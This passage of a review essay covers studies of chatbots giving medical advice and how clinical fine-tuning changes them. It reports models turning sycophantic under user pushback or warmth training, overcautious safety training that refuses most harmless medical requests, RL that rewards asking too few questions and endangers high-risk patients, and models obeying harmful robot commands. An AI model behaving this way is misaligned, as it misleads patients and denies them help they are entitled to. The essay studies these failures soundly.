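The format does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. The clearest example is the version of the asthma case that includes test results. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief, and had low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which can mean that the lungs are starting to fail. ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers, including its answer to the basic version, which had none of the added details. Six other models given that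 same basic version and the same rules chose the emergency department 12 times out of 12, so the rules cannot account for the difference. ChatGPT Health might have done worse because its model was weaker. According to the study's log, it ran on GPT-5 mini at the time, and all six other models are newer.

The symptoms-only version of the asthma case is weaker evidence. ChatGPT Health advised waiting in 15 of 16 answers, but the six models also mostly chose less than emergency care in every format. The physician who audited the six models' answers doubted that either version had to count as an emergency, since the patient could still speak in full sentences. Three doctors who had consulted guidelines judged otherwise, and the guidelines support them more clearly when the test results are available. Still, 15 of the 33 errors behind the headline rate come from the symptoms-only version.

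The replication provides some support for the finding about friends and family. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variations of the ketoacidosis case without test results. It recommended emergency care in all eight where nobody had played down the symptoms, but in only one of the eight where someone had. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. The effect on Claude was larger than the one in the original study and occurred in a case with one correct answer, but this evidence comes from a single case and one of the two models. It is also consistent with the experiments on sycophancy, in which models changed correct answers when a user disputed them.

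The argument that models would make at least as many errors with real patients as with tidy vignettes has less support. When the models had to answer with a letter, they did slightly better on patient-style messages than on the originals. But the rewritten messages kept every detail, and a real patient might not mention having used the inhaler four times. The dispute does not affect the finding that ChatGPT Health sent most people with minor complaints to a doctor, which takes time and money even if it rarely endangers them.

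Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment would let the model ask questions and receive answers the researchers wrote in advance. The profiles from Kempermann and colleagues' study could supply those answers. The teenager would mention her anorexia only if the model asked about her health, and a judge who had read her profile would then rate the advice she received. Such a test could distinguish a model that never asks from one that asks but ignores the reply.

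## Studies of real people and their conversations

Unlike simulated patients, who answer whatever the model asks, real people leave out symptoms, skip questions and ignore good advice. This limits how well a model can tailor its answer and how much the answer helps.

### What gets lost between a person and a model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in late 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants played the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever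 they normally would at home, mostly search engines and the health service's website.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a language model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

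The table shows that information was lost at two stages. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but about 69% of the time when they had only what participants told them. The loss was even larger when participants left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions.

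The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant playing a patient with gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

In another scenario, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first got advice from GPT-4o to lie down in a dark room, and the second got advice to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, though Bean and colleagues present the different answers as inconsistency. The first answer was still dangerous, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

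The trial's participants were acting, and the models it tested are now old. One of the researchers warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. The examples support her warning, but the trial did not find that people who used a model chose worse care than those who didn't.

The trial also casts doubt on tests with simulated patients. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. It also had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

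### Chatbots that ask first

If people don't know which details matter, a chatbot can ask for them. Google has tested this in three projects with people who had real health questions.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) developed Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that asks clarifying questions. In their first interviews, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before answering. When a later version placed its questions inside long answers, only one of ten people directly answered them, and another took them for "rhetorical questions". The researchers then put the questions and the answer in separate columns.

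In the final study, 130 people tried both Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. They found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The two chatbots also differed in layout, and nobody checked whether the advice was more accurate.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to one of five chatbots and had them describe their symptoms. One chatbot let the user lead. Two used the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when a symptom started and what makes it worse, and two chose their own questions. The researchers measured accuracy by checking whether the model's five most likely diagnoses included the one that participants said a clinician had given them.

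The diagnosis was on the list in 77.5% of conversations with standard questions and 72.1% of those in which the model chose the questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. All four questioning chatbots did better than the user-led one, by an average of 27.6% according to the paper. One of the standard versions asked everyone the same questions, so a chatbot may be able to gather the information for a tailored answer without tailoring its questions. For example, a fixed question about other medicines would be enough to reveal that the woman considering apixaban takes ibuprofen.

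Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some of them may have misremembered it. Participants could also report a diagnosis they had received before the conversation, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms.

The third project tested whether a chatbot could help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, compared a plain chatbot with one that asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect and suggested questions for the doctor. Both used the same model.

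| Measure | Plain chatbot | Preparation chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians rated every step safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |

The difference in safety was not significant. The other gains are plausible, but the groups were less comparable than random assignment would normally make them. Of the 5,960 people the researchers randomised, 1,656 started a conversation, and the analysis covers 802. The researchers kept 50% of those who started with the preparation chatbot and 42% of those who started with the plain one. They excluded the rest mostly because the conversations were empty, unrelated to health or begun from the wrong part of the app. The study also excluded pregnant people and those with known mental health disorders, for whom personal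 context can matter a great deal.

Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. This is a good reason not to measure medical quality by patient satisfaction, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. Tan and colleagues tested only for correlations stronger than 0.30, and clinicians rated most conversations highly, which left little variation to correlate. It is also unclear whether the preparation helped at the appointment. Only 59 respondents to the two-week survey had seen a clinician, and 13 of them had used the plain chatbot.

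### Explanations written for one reader

Tailoring can also change how a model explains medical evidence without changing the evidence itself. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 American adults who had no medical training. Each person read three expert-written summaries of medical research. For three other studies, they asked a chatbot questions and then read a summary that GPT-5.2 wrote for them based on that conversation.

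Their average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the personalised ones (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 participants, 27 scored higher and 13 lower. However, everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped. The conversation with the chatbot may also have taught them more than the personalised summary did. As in the appointment study, people's opinions were a poor guide, because their ratings of the summaries did not correlate with how much they understood.

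In a separate experiment, the researchers had five models write summaries with and without a profile of the reader. The profile was a list for the first two measures in the table and a first-person story with the same information for the last.

| Model | Explanations readers wanted that the summary supplied | Added claims that medical papers supported | Summaries that reinforced bias, with the story |
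|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 55% | 64% → 51% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 23% → 31% | 67% → 52% | 0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 24% → 38% | 61% → 51% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34% → 38% | 60% → 46% | 6.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% → 25% | 63% → 55% | 1.0% |

Every model supplied more of what readers wanted but made more unsupported claims. Most claims taken from the original research stayed accurate. In GPT-5.2's summaries, the accurate share fell only from 97.6% to 95.2%. The unsupported claims were mainly in the explanations that models added, which are also what makes a summary useful to a particular reader. Some of these claims may be true, because GPT-5.2 checked each one against only five excerpts from medical papers. Only the three smaller models reinforced bias, and they rarely did.

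Chan and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness and safety, but they measured the two on different summaries. The summaries that participants read were based on the participants' own questions, while those in the table were based on survey profiles. The study therefore can't show whether the people who understood more also picked up more false information.

### Five days with a model that remembers

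In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer, but studied advice about relationships. For five days, 992 adults spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for this advice. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions for one group, had a profile of each person from a questionnaire for another, and had no personal information for a third.

Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept impossible suggestions from it more often. All three groups felt closer to it and found it more useful as the days passed, so without a control group, researchers could have mistaken the effects of familiarity for effects of personalisation.

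Memory may have led people to disclose more. The number of personal details participants revealed rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the memory group did not report more intimate conversations. The average over the five days was 3.34 details with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.052).

None of the topics was medical, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether patients would trust a chatbot more if it knew their history. The possible effect on disclosure is the result most relevant to health. If it also occurs with medical questions, a chatbot with memory would gradually collect more information that it could use to tailor its advice, but that could also leak or mislead it. Patients might not notice how much they were sharing.

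### Conversations people had already had

People may behave differently when they know that researchers are studying them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) avoided this by using past conversations. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. They found 15,555 conversations about health, from 754 people.

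Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of each answer on the 1-to-7 scale that Kempermann and colleagues had used with invented users. Each conversation received the score of its worst answer, and the researchers counted 3 or below as high-risk. The median score was 6 in every country, but the share of high-risk conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. The share was 40% to 48% for questions about a condition or its care, and 8% to 12% for general health information. In one conversation, ChatGPT suggested diet and exercise to someone whose severe anaemia needed urgent treatment.

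These ratings did not account for what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. A model then extracted lasting facts about each user's health and circumstances from those conversations, and Gemini used this profile to score the same answers again. This was possible for 5,657 conversations from 427 people.

| Country | High-risk without the profile | High-risk with the profile |
|---|---|---|
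| India | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 36.5% | 51.1% |

The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk.

The high-risk share rose most for advice on fitness and lifestyle, by 26 to 30 percentage points, to between 55% and 68%. Such advice looks safe because it suits most healthy adults, and people who ask for an exercise plan may not think to mention an old operation. In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting to a user in India who wanted to tone their muscles. The judge scored the answer 6, but lowered this to 1 when the profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine, because the strain could cause a hernia. People who ask about symptoms or medicines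 more often mention the illness that makes an answer risky, so a profile adds less information.

### How far to trust the ratings

The percentages don't describe whole countries. The donors were paid volunteers from an online work platform, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young men. A few heavy users also strongly influence the percentages, since 107 Brazilians supplied almost half of the conversations with a profile.

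No clinician checked the scores. One author read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, but someone who knows that a judge has flagged an answer is likely to find something wrong with it. The ratings also measure risk rather than harm, and nobody knows whether the user who had had surgery lifted the weights.

As in Kempermann and colleagues' study, the judge could subtract a point in the second rating if the user was highly vulnerable. This may account for part of the increase, although the judge could also add a point if the user had strong resources. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the judge also scored the likelihood of harm, its severity and the answer's safeguards, using the same definitions in both ratings, and that all three scores were worse in the rating with the profile. Changes in these three scores explained 87.5% of the variation in the overall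 score's change.

This reply shows that the extra point can't explain everything, but the new instructions could still have affected the scores. Before scoring, the judge had to consider whether the user's age, habits, health, family and finances created additional risks or barriers. Such questions could make any answer look more dangerous, and a longer profile gives the judge more to object to. Rescoring the answers with another participant's profile would test this.

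It is also unclear whether ChatGPT had the information in the profiles. The researchers say that in the high-risk cases they examined, the facts needed to avoid harm were usually already in the user's history. But the model doesn't receive everything in the history that a user can export. OpenAI began adding memory across conversations only in 2024, users can turn it off, and even when it is on, it passes along only part of what they have written. If someone mentioned surgery in 2023 and asked for an exercise plan in a new conversation a month later, ChatGPT could not have known about the operation unless the user mentioned it again. The model is clearly at fault if it ignores something from the same conversation. In other cases, the rating shows that the advice was risky for that person, but the remedy might be better memory or having the model ask about past operations.

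### Why newer models got worse ratings

Without profiles, the share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, for example from 10.9% to 28.9% in India and from 6.2% to 34.6% in Brazil. It fell with GPT-5.2, although there were few conversations with that model. Differences in who used the newer models do not fully explain the rise, because among 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, the high-risk share was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1.

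The scoring method could produce such a rise even if individual answers were no worse. A conversation gets the score of its worst answer, so longer conversations have more chances to receive a high-risk rating. If each answer independently had a 3% chance of that rating, 14% of conversations with five answers would be rated high-risk, compared with 37% of those with 15. The researchers suggest that newer models may sustain longer conversations.

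They also suggest that newer models refuse less often. A model that declines to discuss a dose and recommends a doctor gets a good safety score, even if the patient has no doctor to ask. People may also have brought more serious problems to ChatGPT as they came to trust it. The researchers adjusted for the type of question, but two questions about symptoms can differ greatly in urgency. Sending every version the same questions and scoring each answer separately would be a fairer test. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT improved.

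### What trials and donated conversations can establish

Trials are better at showing what causes a difference. Breda and colleagues assigned people to chatbots at random, so they can attribute the more accurate diagnoses to the questioning. In Bean and colleagues' trial, doctors also decided the right answers in advance, which is hardly possible when people bring their own problems. But researchers choose the scenarios or the task, so a trial cannot show how often a given danger arises in ordinary use.

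Donated conversations show what people ask when nobody has given them a task, and what they reveal over months. They include requests that a researcher writing test cases might never think of, such as an exercise plan for someone who has had bowel surgery. But these conversations can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. A mediocre answer might have delayed a visit to a doctor, or it might have been better than anything else the person could get.

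Researchers could combine the two methods by running a trial within ordinary use. Half of the consenting users who ask for a fitness plan, chosen at random, could get a chatbot that first asks about operations, illnesses and medicines. Comparing injuries and medical visits between the two groups would show whether the questions prevent harm, which satisfaction scores and model judges cannot establish.

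### Asking for someone else

Some people use chatbots to get advice for a child or another person in their care. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations in the donated histories were about a dependant, compared with 1% of men's. The figures were 9% and 4% in Pakistan, 6% and 1% in Brazil, and 3% for both sexes in India. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also cite a study of Microsoft's Copilot in which about one in seven health conversations were about someone the user cared for.

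Mistakes in carers' conversations with chatbots affect people who may never have used one. In one conversation, ChatGPT contradicted guidelines by advising against tuberculosis screening for a baby exposed to the disease. Carers also have to describe symptoms they can't feel, so even a chatbot that asks good questions may get poor answers.

Tailoring also creates a risk that the advice will be adapted to the wrong person. If a mother asks about her son's asthma, a memory system might record the asthma as hers. The profiles in the donated-conversation study may contain the same mistake, because the model that built them was instructed to treat everything in a conversation as describing the user. The judge then considered whether each answer was safe for the user, even if the patient was the user's child.

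A chatbot can also mistake the user's values for the patient's. Suppose the daughter of the 81-year-old woman asks whether her mother should take apixaban. If the daughter is the one who fears bleeding, a chatbot that tailors its answer to her could argue against a drug her mother would want.

Users may share another person's information without that person's consent. A baby can't consent, and an elderly parent may not know that the user has asked a chatbot about them. The people who donated their histories consented for themselves, but their histories also contained details about their relatives' health. A chatbot could reduce some of these problems by asking who the patient is, keeping the patient's details separate from the user's, and letting the user get an answer without the patient's details being stored.

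## How clinical fine-tuning changes the risks

Developers had fine-tuned the chatbots in these studies before anyone asked them about a symptom. A chatbot may therefore ask the right questions but still weigh the answers as its trainers would. The extent of this influence depends on the training method and on who supplied the examples, comparisons or scores.

### Whose judgement a model learns

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and a reference answer to each, then adjust the model's weights to make those answers more likely. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each word of the reference answer, summed over the answer. A word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. The model learns to imitate whoever wrote the answers, whether that was a doctor, an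 exam board or another language model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, *r*. They usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability *σ*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). This is called the Bradley–Terry model.
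3. They adjust the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for changing too much: E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* D<sub>KL</sub>(*π*<sub>θ</sub> ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *π*<sub>θ</sub> the model in training and *π*<sub>ref</sub> a frozen copy from before this stage. D<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the two models' answers differ, and *β* sets how heavily that difference is penalized. In medicine, expert practitioners often do the ranking, according to *Large language models linking traditional Chinese medicine knowledge and clinical practice*, so the model learns what they consider a good answer.

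Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of answers. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, it has the same optimum as RLHF, as Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, point out. Its loss is:

*L*(*θ*) = −E[ log *σ*( *β* log( *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) ) − *β* log( *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) ) ) ]

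- *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one.
- *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*, and *θ* stands for its weights.
- *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the same probability in the frozen copy.
- *β* is the penalty weight. A smaller *β* lets the model move further from the copy.
- *σ* is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, and E is the average over all the pairs.

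At the start the two models are identical, so every pair has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on the judgement of whoever marks the pairs of answers. To train a Chinese medical model, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2025, *IIMedGPT*) had doctors and medical postgraduates rate answers for safety first, then professionalism, then fluency. None of these criteria covers whether an answer fits what the patient values.

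Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards suits tasks that a program can score, such as a dose calculation. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task, the program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. People write the scoring rules but don't judge individual answers. If those rules fix how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke, the model learns to apply the same trade-off to every patient.

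### How a minority preference disappears

Suppose raters see a case with two reasonable treatments, and 70% prefer A while 30% prefer B. To fit their choices, the reward model needs *σ*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) = 0.7, which gives a reward gap of

*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

The model that best satisfies the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) e<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>. Its odds of recommending A over B are therefore the original odds multiplied by e<sup>0.85/*β*</sup>, or (7/3)<sup>1/*β*</sup>. The table is for a model that started with equal odds.

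| Penalty weight *β* | Odds of A over B | Share of answers recommending B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 17 to 1 | 6% |
| 0.1 | About 4,800 to 1 | 0.02% |

Values this small are normal. Rahman and colleagues used 0.1, while Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. Training usually stops short of the theoretical optimum, so a real model may be less lopsided than the one in the table. But the shift toward the majority preference is clear, and a preference that almost a third of raters hold can nearly vanish from the advice.

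A larger *β* would not solve the problem, because even at *β* = 1 the model recommends B to 30% of patients chosen at random. The solution is to include the patient's values in the prompt. If the training cases include patients who say they fear bleeding more than a stroke, and raters mostly choose B for them, the model can learn to recommend A to some patients and B to others. A small *β* then helps, because it makes the model follow each patient's values consistently.

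This only works if the raters respect those values. A doctor who always marks apixaban as the better answer, whatever the patient says, teaches the model to override the patient. Developers can also remove disagreement before training begins. When Zhang and colleagues' raters disagreed, a medical expert made the final decision. This is sensible for a factual error but discards information if both answers were reasonable.

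### What clinical fine-tuning improves

Savage and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO) in two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on four kinds of task. The source of the judgement differed between tasks.

| Task | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary tract infection | A physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis |
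| Sort patients' messages | One physician's decision | The other option |
| Answer medical exam questions | The official answer | A random wrong option |
| Summarise hospital notes | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary |

The next table shows the results. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its reported cases that are correct.

| Task | Llama 3: original → supervised → DPO | Mistral: original → supervised → DPO |
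|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection (F1) | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Exam questions (correct) | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summaries (out of 5) | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |
| Whether a physician or an assistant should reply (F1) | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |

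Supervised fine-tuning was enough for the infection task, which has a simple rule. DPO significantly improved results on most of the other tasks but needed two to four times as much computing. Savage and colleagues suggest that training on bad answers as well as good ones helps a model recognise more complex patterns. The exception was urgency, where DPO helped Llama but not Mistral, so a hospital can't assume that the method makes triage safer.

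The summary scores are weaker evidence because GPT-4 both wrote the reference summaries and graded the results. The message task also provides little evidence about decisions that depend on a patient's preferences, since the researchers left out ambiguous messages. The experiment shows that a small model can learn a doctor's decisions from a few thousand examples or fewer, but none of the judgements came from patients.

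DPO can also make a model more certain without making it much more accurate. In Rahman and colleagues' very small medical model, DPO sharply widened the gap in probability between right and wrong exam answers but changed accuracy only slightly.

### When safety training turns into refusal

A medical model should refuse to help a doctor falsify records, but it should explain how referrals work. Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, trained four small models on invented requests of both kinds. Each cycle had four steps:

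1. The model answers every request.
2. A judge labels each answer as accepting, cautious or refusing. In the first experiment, the model judged its own answers.
3. Training uses single answers labelled acceptable or unacceptable (a method called KTO), then pairs of answers (DPO).
4. The better of the two resulting versions enters the next cycle.

After one cycle, the safety score of Meditron-8B, which had extra training on medical texts, rose from 0.57 to 0.81. The other three models gained 0.04 to 0.08. But Meditron also responded to 79% of harmless requests with caution or refusal, up from 17%.

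The safety score alone doesn't reflect how bad this trade-off was, because about a quarter of the requests were harmless and a model that refused everything would still score about 0.75. Nghiem and colleagues also define a combined score that gives 60% of the weight to safety and 40% to answering harmless requests, and Meditron's fell from 0.67 to 0.57. Some of the cautious answers may still have been useful, but a patient who cannot get a plain explanation of her medicine may stop asking or turn to a worse source. The loss of helpfulness was smaller for Mistral-7B, whose safety score rose from 0.56 to 0.60 while its rate of wrongful caution or refusal rose from 17% to 23%.

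Medical fine-tuning does not reliably make models safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, April 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models broke medical ethics less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

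Whether clinical fine-tuning helped or hurt depended on the model. The UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse. Google's MedGemma did worse in its 4-billion-parameter version and better in its 27-billion-parameter version. The experiment tested whether models obey harmful orders to a robot, which is a different failure from giving a patient bad advice, so it cannot show which medical models advise patients most safely.

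The Aloe result is surprising because the developers had trained the models specifically for safety. In *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025) describe using DPO against bias, toxicity and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They report significant improvements, including against jailbreaks the models had not seen in training. Both findings can be true if the training covered the dangers in one test but not those in the other.

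Safety instructions in the prompt can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. When Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to behave responsibly, the smaller MedGemma's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. Any test of a safer medical model should therefore include harmless requests.

### Rewards for asking the right questions

Studies with real users suggest that chatbots should ask more questions. Training can teach them to ask fewer. In November 2026, Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained the smaller MedGemma on three simulated tasks: reviewing repeat prescriptions, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing the intensity of blood-thinning treatment. The model could request one finding at a time before choosing an action. Its reward was

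*R* = *U* − 0.03*n*,

where *U* is the value of the action for that patient's true condition and *n* is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. Because the researchers wrote the simulator, they could also calculate the best possible sequence of questions.

With this reward alone, GRPO raised the model's average score for chest and abdominal pain but made it ask fewer questions. For a second version, the researchers gave extra credit during training for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. For a third, they trained questioning and deciding separately. They scored all versions with the original reward.

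| Training | Average score, all patients | Average score, high-risk patients | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Reward for the outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Extra credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Questioning and deciding trained separately | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

The ideal was about 3.9 questions. The high-risk column is only an illustration, because it covers two of 60 patients. The benefit of the extra credit is clearer for the 35 moderate-risk patients. At least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible score for 38% of them with the outcome reward and 67% with the extra credit.

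The same problem appeared with repeat prescriptions, this time with seven high-risk patients. After supervised fine-tuning, the model asked an average of 2.8 questions. Outcome-only reinforcement learning then cut this to 1.3. It raised the overall score from 0.318 to 0.431 but lowered the score for high-risk patients from 0.195 to 0.032, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have released the more dangerous model.

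The amount of extra credit needs careful adjustment. In the blood-thinner task, the ideal number of questions was about 2.8. The model asked 1.4 with no extra credit, 2.7 with a moderate amount and 4.1 with twice that amount. Even with moderate credit, the model scored slightly below the untrained model overall, because asking questions could improve the decision only a little in this task.

Reinforcement learning also failed to repair gaps in earlier training. When the researchers removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the supervised data for chest and abdominal pain, the model scored well on average but badly on high-risk patients, and neither improved version of GRPO restored reliable behaviour. When they removed all the high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO had no successes to reinforce. Rare but dangerous conditions therefore need to be in the supervised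 data before reinforcement learning begins.

Most of these results come from a single training run, and the patients were simulated. The blood-thinner task also leaves out patients' preferences. A fixed table scores each treatment using only the patient's clotting and bleeding risks, so the 81-year-old woman's fear of bleeding could not affect the score. Rewarding a model for asking about her values would do little good unless her answer could also change which treatment counts as best.

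### Training for warmth

Developers often train chatbots to sound friendly, and frightened patients may welcome that. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the side effects of this training in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which first appeared in 2025. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies warmer while keeping their content, then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on them. Only the first row of the table is purely medical, as the others average medical questions with trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

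| Questions | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions in conversational form | 8.6 points |
| All four kinds of question | 7.4 points |
| All four, when the user expressed sadness | 11.9 points |
| All four, when the user stated a false belief | 11 points |

To check whether any fine-tuning would have increased errors, they trained three of the models on cold versions of the replies. These models made about as many errors as the original models, or fewer. This suggests that warmth caused the increase, although warm and cold replies may differ in more than tone.

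In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that empathy causes these declines. They trained three models on similar conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm ones.

| Model and medical test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 59% | 57% | 56% |
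| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 43% | 42% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, exam questions | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 49% | 37% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1, exam questions | 68% | 58% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 47% | 37% | 37% |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy even when the tone was unchanged, and a warmer tone lowered it by at most two more points. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between casual conversations and the tasks in the tests.

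The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained their models on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and two of those models were smaller than any in the cold comparison, so the training itself may have done more damage. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice medical exam questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for open-ended answers. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and maths, so the harm may appear mainly in open conversation, which is where patients would encounter it.

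Shi and colleagues also found that instructing Llama to be warm, without any training, cut its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%. A mismatch in training data cannot explain this drop. But the same instruction raised the model's maths score from 39% to 65%, so it changed more than the model's tone.

They propose matching the tone to the task, with a professional tone for medical questions and a warm one for emotional support. When the training examples were closer to the tests, this raised the rate at which Llama resisted sycophancy from 3.7% to 9.6%, which is still very low. A patient's message also often needs both tones. The woman who writes that she is terrified of bleeding to death needs a kind response to her fear and accurate information about how likely that is.

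### When bad medical advice spreads

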